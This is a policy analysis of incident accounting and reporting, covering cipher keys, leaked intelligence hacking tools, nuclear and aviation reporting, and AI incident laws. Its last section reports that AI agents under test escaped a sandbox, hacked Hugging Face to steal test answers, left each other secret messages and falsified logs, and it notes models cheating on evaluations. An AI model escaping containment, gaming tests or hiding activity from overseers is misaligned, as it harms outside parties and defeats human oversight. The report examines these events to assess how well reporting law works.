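
| What the incident involves | Report due after discovery |
|---|---|
| A key in use or due for use within 15 days; any theft, espionage or unauthorised copying | 24 hours |
| A key due for use later, an expired key or a reserve key | 48 hours |
| Anything else | 72 hours |

An internal inquiry does not excuse a late report. The Navy treats a key that was lost and then found as compromised unless it can be sure that the key was secure throughout, because somebody could have copied it in the meantime. The loss of a drum of plutonium, by contrast, ends when the plant recovers the drum with its contents intact.

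The Navy's manual has a less cautious rule for cases where someone with access to keys goes absent without leave. The unit must inventory everything that person could have reached, and it records "no compromise" if nothing is missing and there is no evidence of theft or defection. That inference would be reasonable for plutonium, but a sailor could photograph the keys before leaving and the inventory would still find nothing missing.

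### Keys delivered as files

Keys used to arrive on paper or punched tape, but many now arrive electronically. The Navy's software records who deletes a key, so an account manager can delete one without a witness. Serial numbers have mostly disappeared, and only electronic keys marked "copy none, move once" have an accounting number. This makes sense because a number can't distinguish between identical copies.

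If a computer fails and staff restore it from a backup tape, keys they had already destroyed reappear in the account and they have to destroy them again, which never happened with paper keys.

Encryption makes some of the accounting unnecessary. The previous version of the instruction, DoD (2008), required units to account for unencrypted keys but let them choose whether to track encrypted ones in the same way. A thief who copies an encrypted key can't use it without the second key that decrypts it, so custodians can concentrate on protecting that key. The Navy allows units to send suitably encrypted keys over an unclassified network. A ship that receives a replacement key by radio doesn't have to keep a local record of it, but the sender does.

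### Expiry and the Walker spy ring

Each key is valid for a fixed time, which may be as short as a day. A spy who copies one day's key can read that day's messages but not the next day's. If the Navy suspects a compromise, the authority in charge of the key can order everyone to replace it early, and holders generally have 12 hours to destroy the old one. Secure telephones receive a list of compromised keys when they call in for new ones. The Navy therefore does not have to find the stolen copies or know how many exist.

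Replacing a key does not protect messages an enemy has already recorded, because the old key still decrypts them. Expiry also helps much less against a thief who has access to each new key.

John Walker sold American naval secrets to the Soviet Union for 18 years, partly while serving as a custodian of cryptographic material in Norfolk, Virginia, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). He also recruited a friend, his brother and his son. As custodian, he copied the cryptographic keys he was responsible for, and each new edition gave him more to sell.

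In a thesis on one of the systems that Walker betrayed, Army major Laura Heath concludes that the Navy's auditing methods were "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying" (abstract reproduced in Schneier, *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, 2009). She also blames cursory background checks and the large number of people with access. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 after his former wife informed on him. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) reports that he thought he might have carried on if she had not.

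Better bookkeeping would not have caught Walker, though more secure equipment might have limited what he could copy. The Navy's current manual describes "benign" delivery methods, which prevent anyone who handles a key, including the custodian who signs for it, from reading it.

### The CIA's stolen hacking tools

In spring 2016 a CIA employee copied a large collection of hacking tools from the network where the agency's programmers wrote them. The agency's WikiLeaks Task Force reported on the theft in October 2017. Wyden (2020), a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, released a redacted excerpt that the Justice Department had used as evidence in court.

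The task force estimated that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, almost 190 times as much. It could not be more precise because the network did not monitor user activity and had no robust audit of its servers. Users shared administrator passwords, could reach old data indefinitely and faced no effective controls on removable drives. Yet the network had passed its security certification and met all the agency's requirements at the time, so an inspector checking compliance would have found nothing wrong.

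The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced on 7 March 2017 that it had the tools. The task force admitted that if the thief had given them to a hostile state instead, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same would be true of the vast majority of data on comparable CIA systems.

Investigators then had to use what WikiLeaks published to work out what had been taken. They believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to remove. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools even though the folder contained newer ones that were easier to use. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on assuming that WikiLeaks would have published the best material it had.

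A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft in 2022. Prosecutors matched the published files to a backup from 3 March 2016 and showed that somebody had opened that backup on 20 April. They also accused Schulte of deleting logs to hide what he had done. Computers can therefore retain evidence of copying, but investigators found it only after WikiLeaks published the files. Monitoring that a programmer could not switch off might have alerted the agency when the files were copied.

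The CIA had no equivalent of an emergency key change. According to the task force, the agency's programmers had concentrated on building tools and had not prepared "mitigation packages" in case they leaked. The Washington Post, quoted by Schneier in *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, reported that the agency had to shut down some intelligence operations.

### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that most experts attribute to the NSA. The agency has never publicly confirmed this, but the code contained a 16-character string that also appears in an NSA manual leaked by Edward Snowden.

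In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in the way Windows shares files. Four weeks later, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, forcing hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in another attack, NotPetya, which by a White House estimate caused $10 billion of damage worldwide.

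Microsoft had fixed the flaw in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. A fix is the closest thing to revoking a stolen hacking tool, because the tool no longer works on computers with the update. But although the Navy can order every holder of a key to replace it within hours, nobody could make millions of computer owners install the update. Many still had not installed it when NotPetya struck more than three months later.

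Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home up to 50 terabytes of data over about two decades. He went to prison for keeping classified material, but prosecutors never charged him with giving it to anyone.

Outsiders can also copy a tool when its owner uses it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used variants of some of these tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec suggested that the group might have reconstructed them from network traffic captured during an attack. If so, even a complete log of every copy inside the NSA would not have shown the loss.

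### Reporting exports of encryption

Governments have even less control over software that companies sell to the public. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence. It generally let companies export mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found a key in eight days by trying values on about 120 computers.

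American companies complained that foreign customers would not buy such weak products. Stronger software spread abroad anyway, including Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, which reached other countries over the internet soon after its release in 1991. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether to charge him with illegal export, then dropped the case. The controls did not cover printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt a later version by scanning more than 6,000 pages of printed source code.

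Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued in court that source code was speech protected by the US Constitution. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999. The full court decided to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before the court could reach a decision. Companies could then export most encryption products after a technical review, whatever their key length.

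Exporters still have to report to the Commerce Department. For many ordinary products, they send an annual list of what they make, without naming customers. For some more sensitive products, such as powerful network equipment, they submit technical details in advance and report twice a year on who received the product and how many units. These sales reports leave out free, anonymous downloads, since the exporter would not know the recipients.

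People who published encryption source code online had to email the US government the code's web address. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped this requirement for code that uses standard cryptography. Officials can use the remaining reports to learn which products exist and who bought some of them, but not to count the copies abroad or get any back.

### Licences for intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added systems for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software" to its list of controlled goods and technologies. This category includes the spyware that companies sell to police and intelligence agencies. When the United States proposed its own version of the controls in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a software flaw. In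 2017 the group exempted the disclosure of flaws and the response to attacks, and the American rules took effect in 2022.

Licensing has given governments some power over sellers. Italy allowed the spyware company Hacking Team to export to many countries under a single licence. In 2015 hackers published the company's internal files, which showed sales to Sudan and other repressive governments. Italy withdrew the licence the next year. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence, although the company had already closed.

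But licensing does little to prevent abuse if the government approves the buyer. Israel licensed NSO Group's exports of Pegasus, and clients used it to spy on journalists and opposition politicians. Outsiders discovered much of this by examining infected phones rather than export records.

A licence also does not stop an employee from stealing the software. Like Walker, Peter Williams was entrusted with protecting the secrets he sold. He ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. In October 2025 he admitted stealing at least eight components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker.

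### Conditions for accounting to work

The military can account for keys in detail because it issues few copies of each, vets the people who hold them and can replace a key at any time. Each of the other secrets lacks at least one of these advantages.

| Secret | Copies | Authorised holders | Can the owner make a stolen copy useless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military keys | Limited | Vetted staff | Yes, for future messages |
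| CIA and NSA hacking tools | Limited, but easy for staff to duplicate | Vetted staff | Only where computer owners install a fix |
| Commercial encryption software | Millions | Almost anyone | No |
| Commercial spyware | Limited by the seller | Client governments | Sometimes, if it needs the seller's servers or updates |

Signed receipts and witnessed destruction are practical only when there are few copies. Vetting makes theft less likely, but Walker, Schulte and Martin had all passed vetting. Incident reports are most valuable when the owner can revoke what was lost, because a quick report then limits the damage even if nobody finds the thief. A developer whose AI model weights are stolen is in a worse position than the Navy, because training a new model does not stop the stolen one from working.

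## What makes people report incidents?

A navy can replace a lost cipher key within hours, but only if somebody admits to losing it. The person who knows most about an accident is often the one who caused it, and if they report it, they may lose their licence or their employer may be fined. A government can punish people for failing to report an accident only if it learns of the accident some other way. How a reporting rule is worded, and what happens to people who obey it, therefore largely determine which incidents the authorities hear about.

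### A warning before a crash

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), an aviation safety newsletter, reports that this airline warned its own pilots but had no system for passing the details to other airlines' pilots. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, the airline had also reported the incident, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it did not know what to do with the information.

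The earlier flight was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are usually much more common than disasters, and the people involved survive to explain what happened. Suppose that a hazard causes a disaster with probability p each time it occurs, and that people report a fraction r of the near misses. The chance that at least one report arrives before the first disaster is then

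r(1 − p) ÷ [r(1 − p) + p]

If p is 1%, this comes to 50% when people report one near miss in a hundred, 83% when they report one in twenty and 95% when they report one in five. Even patchy reporting is therefore useful if somebody acts on the first report, which nobody outside the airline did in 1974.

Near-miss reports help predict a disaster only if the near misses share a cause with it. In 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed with fuel, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its plants were safe. Reports of slips and falls are little help in predicting such an overflow.

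### Triggers and deadlines

The table compares six reporting systems.

| System | Reporting trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor events | Emergencies and listed failures, some of them harmless | 1, 4 or 8 hours | NRC | No immunity |
| US lost radioactive sources | Missing material above a set quantity | Immediately or within 30 days | NRC or state regulator | No immunity |
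| IAEA Incident and Trafficking Database | Radioactive material outside regulatory control | None that binds states | IAEA, which informs other members | States choose what to disclose |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anything the reporter thinks unsafe | 10 days, to qualify for protection | NASA | Names removed, most penalties waived |
| US cyber reporting law (duty not yet in force) | Substantial incident, or ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a payment | Federal cyber agency | Regulators may not punish a victim on the basis of its report alone |
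| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaw that attackers are using, or severe incident | 24 hours, then fuller reports | National response team and EU cyber agency | Reporting does not in itself increase liability |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, American reactor operators must report by telephone within one hour of declaring an emergency. They have four hours if the protection system unexpectedly shuts down a running reactor, and eight if they discover something that could have prevented a safety system from working. The eight-hour rule covers near misses, because it applies even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Operators must also call back if the plant's condition worsens or the plant behaves in a way they do not understand.

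The deadline for reporting a lost radioactive source depends on how dangerous the loss is. The NRC sets a reference quantity for each isotope. If at least 1,000 times that quantity is missing and members of the public could be exposed, the holder must report the loss by telephone immediately. If more than ten times the quantity is missing, the holder has 30 days to call, and need not call if the source is found within that time. Within 30 days of calling, the holder must also submit a written account of the circumstances and the attempts at recovery.

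The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the European Union, splits the report into stages because a short deadline leaves little time to find out what happened. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says the duty to report took effect on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send a brief warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a flaw, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the reporting website is running.

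The American equivalent is well behind schedule. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies do not have to report under it until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes the detailed rule, which was due in autumn 2025. CISA sent its final version to the White House on 1 October 2026 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the rule was still awaiting review and that CISA had meanwhile added questions about attackers' methods to its existing form.

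### Recipients, protection and feedback

Pilots have a reason not to report their mistakes to the FAA, because it can suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with funding from the FAA. The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA keeps reporters' identities confidential. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may call the reporter with questions. NASA then sends back the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it, removes identifying details from the record and destroys the original. The FAA is not allowed to ask who sent a report.

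If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, the pilot can produce the strip as proof of having reported it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence.

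NASA has no authority to fix reported problems, so it sends alerts to organisations that do. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could mistake for part of an active taxiway. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. It also publishes edited accounts, the kind of information the TWA crew needed, so that pilots can learn from each other's mistakes.

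CISA will have more power to investigate. If it suspects that a company has failed to report an incident, it can demand information and then issue a subpoena. It may pass anything it gets by subpoena to prosecutors and regulators, so a company that reports on time is better protected than one that waits for CISA to find out.

Confidentiality is harder to arrange for software flaws because a report can help an attacker. In 2023 dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that a government collection of unfixed flaws would attract hackers and spies. Under the final version of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a national response team can delay passing a report to its counterparts in exceptional circumstances, and the European Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025. A delay protects the information but leaves defenders in other countries unaware of a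 flaw that attackers are already using.

### Does protection increase reporting?

In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers and pilots confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported mistakes. The same law made reporting compulsory and failure to report punishable. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. Protection probably accounts for much of the increase, since controllers had already known about their mistakes before the law. But there was no control group, and the figures cannot separate the effect of protection from that of the threat of punishment for not reporting.

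ASRS itself is weaker evidence. Reports have risen from about 400 a month in its early days, but air traffic has also grown, electronic forms have replaced many paper ones, and some airlines' own programmes now forward reports automatically.

Hospitals are better places to measure under-reporting, because researchers can look for harm in patients' records and then check whether anybody reported it. David Classen and colleagues did this in 2011 with 795 patient records from three American hospitals. A systematic review of the records found 354 cases in which treatment had harmed a patient, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

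In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published a larger study of the same kind, covering older and disabled patients in the federal Medicare programme. Hospital reporting systems had captured an estimated 14% of the harm that reviewers found. In about 60% of all the cases, staff had not thought they were supposed to report the event. Immunity would not help in those cases, but a clearer trigger for reporting might. In about another quarter of all the cases, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time.

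Lack of feedback discourages people too. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six South Australian hospitals in 2006. The barrier they cited most often, by about 60% of each group, was never hearing what became of a report. These motives are self-reported, and some people may prefer to blame the system than to admit fear or laziness. Still, feedback is easier to provide than immunity because it doesn't require forgiving anyone.

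### Objections to reporting systems

Counts of reports are a poor measure of danger because they also depend on how willing people are to report. AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025) describes an American programme for business and charter flights in which monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The organisers suggested that seasonal effects and better safety might explain the fall, but warned that employees might have taken part less. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that the better-led units had more recorded drug errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to discuss them.

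Reports should be used to discover hazards, and the frequency of those hazards should be measured another way, such as with flight recorders or reviews of patients' records. NASA does not verify the reports it receives. That would be a serious defect in a set of statistics, but it matters less for discovering hazards, because an airport that learns of a problem with a painted X can check it directly.

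A broad reporting requirement could also send a regulator too many trivial reports. The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations (PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*, 2026), and companies complained that its definition of an incident would flood CISA with reports of minor ones (Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

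The NRC has been narrowing its reporting triggers for decades. According to NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, operators in 1980 had to report 12 types of event, all within an hour. Later amendments removed some types and introduced the longer deadlines. In 2018 the industry's trade association asked the NRC to abolish all immediate notifications except those for emergencies. Furstenau (2024), in *Proposed Rule*, presented a staff compromise that would drop six triggers, including the one for conditions that could have disabled a safety system. The staff argued that inspectors and later written reports would still cover significant events. One colleague formally disagreed, arguing partly that the public would learn less and that the work of finding out about events would shift to the inspectors stationed at each plant. All six triggers were still in force in July 2026.

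Dropping them was estimated to save a net $3.7 million or so over the life of the rule, which is very little for an industry of this size. The NRC doesn't seem overwhelmed by reports either. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026) estimates that licensees of all types make 563 telephone notifications a year, or about three every two days. Where there are too many events, a regulator can have licensees record the minor ones instead of reporting them. For example, under a rule reproduced by FindLaw, nuclear plants must tell the NRC within eight hours about signs that somebody is planning a cyberattack, but they record ordinary weaknesses in their own files. CISA will have a harder job because it must deal with hundreds of thousands of organisations and has no inspector stationed at each.

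The FAA's conditions remove much of the risk that immunity will shield negligence. Deliberate violations and accidents do not qualify, and NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The waiver covers only the penalty, so the FAA can still investigate any violation it discovers for itself. A drawback is that NASA may know of a careless pilot whom it can't identify to the FAA. But without the promise of confidentiality, that pilot would probably not have written to NASA, and the FAA would be no better informed.

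A voluntary database will miss incidents that its members choose to hide. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database has 145 participating countries and recorded 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, according to Physics Today. About 8% were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and in another 24% the intent was unclear. The agency classifies each case using the form the reporting state fills in. In 2023 only 31 countries reported any incidents, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The database doesn't show whether the others had no incidents or chose not to report them.

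A government that has lost material through its own negligence, or is diverting it, has little reason to report it. But smuggled material sometimes crosses a border, and another country can then report it. In 2006 police in Georgia arrested a Russian man with about 80 grams of highly enriched uranium, which no country has publicly admitted losing. The database is also useful for thefts that states are willing to disclose. More than half of the 730 recorded thefts and attempted thefts took place during authorised transport, and the share has risen to nearly 70% in the past decade (Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). Regulators can act on that without knowing about every theft. When the state itself is the suspect, though, inspection is the only one of these methods that has much chance of working.

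### One flaw under two rules

Suppose engineers at an American reactor discover a flaw in the electronic controllers of both of its emergency cooling pumps. Anyone who could send the controllers a certain message could make them freeze. Nobody has done so, and the pumps have passed every test.

The operator must telephone the NRC within eight hours because the flaw could have prevented the plant from removing heat after an accident. The NRC can then ask other plants whether they use the same controller. If only one pump had the flaw and the other was working, the operator would not have to call, because the rule excuses the failure of a single component with a working backup. Under the staff's 2024 proposal, the operator would not have to call in either case, and the NRC might wait up to 60 days for a written report.

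The manufacturer also sells the controller in Europe, and the plant tells it about the flaw the same day. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the manufacturer to report the flaw but doesn't require it to, because no attacker is using it. Three months later, somebody uses the flaw to stop the pumps at an Italian waterworks. Once the manufacturer has reliable evidence of the attack, it has 24 hours to send a first warning to the European authorities, who may not have heard of the flaw before.

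## Do AI incident laws catch the incidents that matter?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents. In summer 2026, AI programs that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and California officials concluded that their state's law did not require a report. The state laws mostly apply only after someone has died or been injured, so they leave out many near misses, as well as thefts of model weights that have not yet caused harm.

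### Three state laws with one trigger

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold is ten times the European Union's for a model that poses systemic risk. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties.

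New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use nearly the same definitions. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, says SB 315 was signed on 6 July.

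| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
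| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| State's annual summaries begin | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Every frontier developer has to report, but the penalties apply only to large ones, so a smaller developer that fails to report breaks the law without risking a fine. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

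All three laws define a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

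A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

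The rule on model weights is weak. The developer may be the only one who can warn the government of a theft, but it does not have to report the theft under this category until someone has been injured or killed. By then the thief, or whoever bought the copy, has had time to use it. By contrast, a company that loses a gram of plutonium must call the NRC within an hour, even if nobody has been harmed.

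California's law contains a second, wider definition that includes theft of weights resulting in property damage or loss. But this definition is in the whistleblower section, where it helps determine which employees the law protects. It does not widen what the company has to report.

The reports can also be very short. The developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it in "a short and plain statement". On California's and New York's forms, the developer also states whether the incident arose from its internal use of a model. All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws.

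Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Officials could then learn of a dangerous test before anyone is hurt, but only if the company has assessed the danger and included it in the summary.

In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. If so, the gaps in California's definition matter well beyond California.

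### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and so covers more models. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

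This duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

A code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets more precise deadlines. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. The deadline for the first report runs from when the developer learns that its model played a part:

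- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer has to analyse the causes, including any safeguards that failed, and report related patterns it has noticed, such as near misses. This is much closer to what an accident investigator would want than California's short statement.

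The table applies both sets of rules to four imaginary events.

| Event | State laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days |
| A model breaks into another company's network and nobody is hurt | Report only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes | Report within five days if the breach is serious |
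| A developer loses control of a model and one person is badly injured | Report | Report within 15 days |
| A model does serious and irreversible damage to a power grid but injures nobody | Usually report only if the damage exceeds $1 billion | Report within two days |

But the code goes further than the Act, and a developer could exploit the difference. The Act defines serious incidents by the harm they do, so a company might argue that a theft of weights with no visible consequences is not a serious incident. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which could cover an internal test of an unreleased model. OpenAI was running such a test when its agents reached Hugging Face.

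### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public website where people share open-weight models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company disclosed that it had detected a serious security breach and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible.

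*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what OpenAI and Hugging Face had made public by late July. OpenAI was testing how well agents running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, could attack computer systems. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Apparently without being told to, the agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

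A few months before the Hugging Face incident, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Some people dismissed such results as artificial. In hindsight they look like near misses, but the state laws would not have required anyone to report them. The Hugging Face incident was harder to dismiss because it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

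In late August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a report with more details on the incident. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that agents inside OpenAI's systems had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board the agents were using, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

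### Did the law require a report?

Nobody died or was injured, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had to report the incident under SB 53 only if it met every condition in the category on deception. Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law, reviewed the conditions in July and found each one open to dispute.

For the incident to qualify, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They had got past their restrictions and tried to pass the company's test with stolen answers, which sounds deceptive. But they may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified logs that METR and Redwood later described make it much easier to argue that they were deceptive.

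The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were in a test, but it was meant to measure their skill at attacking systems inside a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it wasn't designed to find out whether the agents would escape and attack a real company, so they thought this condition was arguably met. The wording supports them, because SB 53 has no general exemption for what happens during testing.

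Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to satisfy was the last one, that the event demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. Greater skill at cyberattacks makes a future disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and the legislature presumably did not want a report on each one.

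A reasonable counterargument is that the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents had done both. If hundreds of agents can do this during a routine test, a much more damaging attack is more plausible than before. Whether that is a "material" increase depends on how likely people had thought such an attack was, and the law does not specify whose estimate to use.

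A company has to report an event only if it meets all three conditions, so moderate doubts about each one combine into a larger doubt about whether it must report. Suppose a company's lawyers put the chances of an event meeting the three conditions at 80%, 80% and 30%. If these are independent, the chance that it meets all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 19%. A company that reports only when it thinks it probably has to would not report this event.

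California's emergency office reached the same conclusion. On 10 August its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing of state lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the falsified logs. His conclusion is defensible on the facts now public, but far from obvious.

### How the facts became public

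The public first learned of the attack because the victim, Hugging Face, detected the breach and announced it. OpenAI then volunteered that its agents were responsible. If the agents had chosen a target with weaker security monitoring, that target might never have detected the breach.

OpenAI also chose to let METR and Redwood investigate, and it set the limits of their investigation. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. At the company's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted appropriately, given what it knew and when.

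The report therefore explained much more about the agents than about the company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a policy group, praised the researchers' work but said it hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. He thought the company seemed to have carried on as usual despite warning signs. OpenAI did not respond to Mission Local's request for comment.

What OpenAI knew and when would be central to any legal case, because the reporting deadlines in all three states depend on it. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. If a company could avoid examining its own warning signs, or keep investigators away from them, it could dispute when the 15 days began. New York's and Illinois's laws make this somewhat harder, because their 72-hour deadlines can start running once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

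Companies do not voluntarily disclose every incident. After OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed further cases in which agents had acted without authorisation, some involving other organisations' systems. But OpenAI's connection to a May incident, in which agents hijacked a German website, emerged only through reporting by Reuters. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these cases either.

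### The argument over a wider trigger

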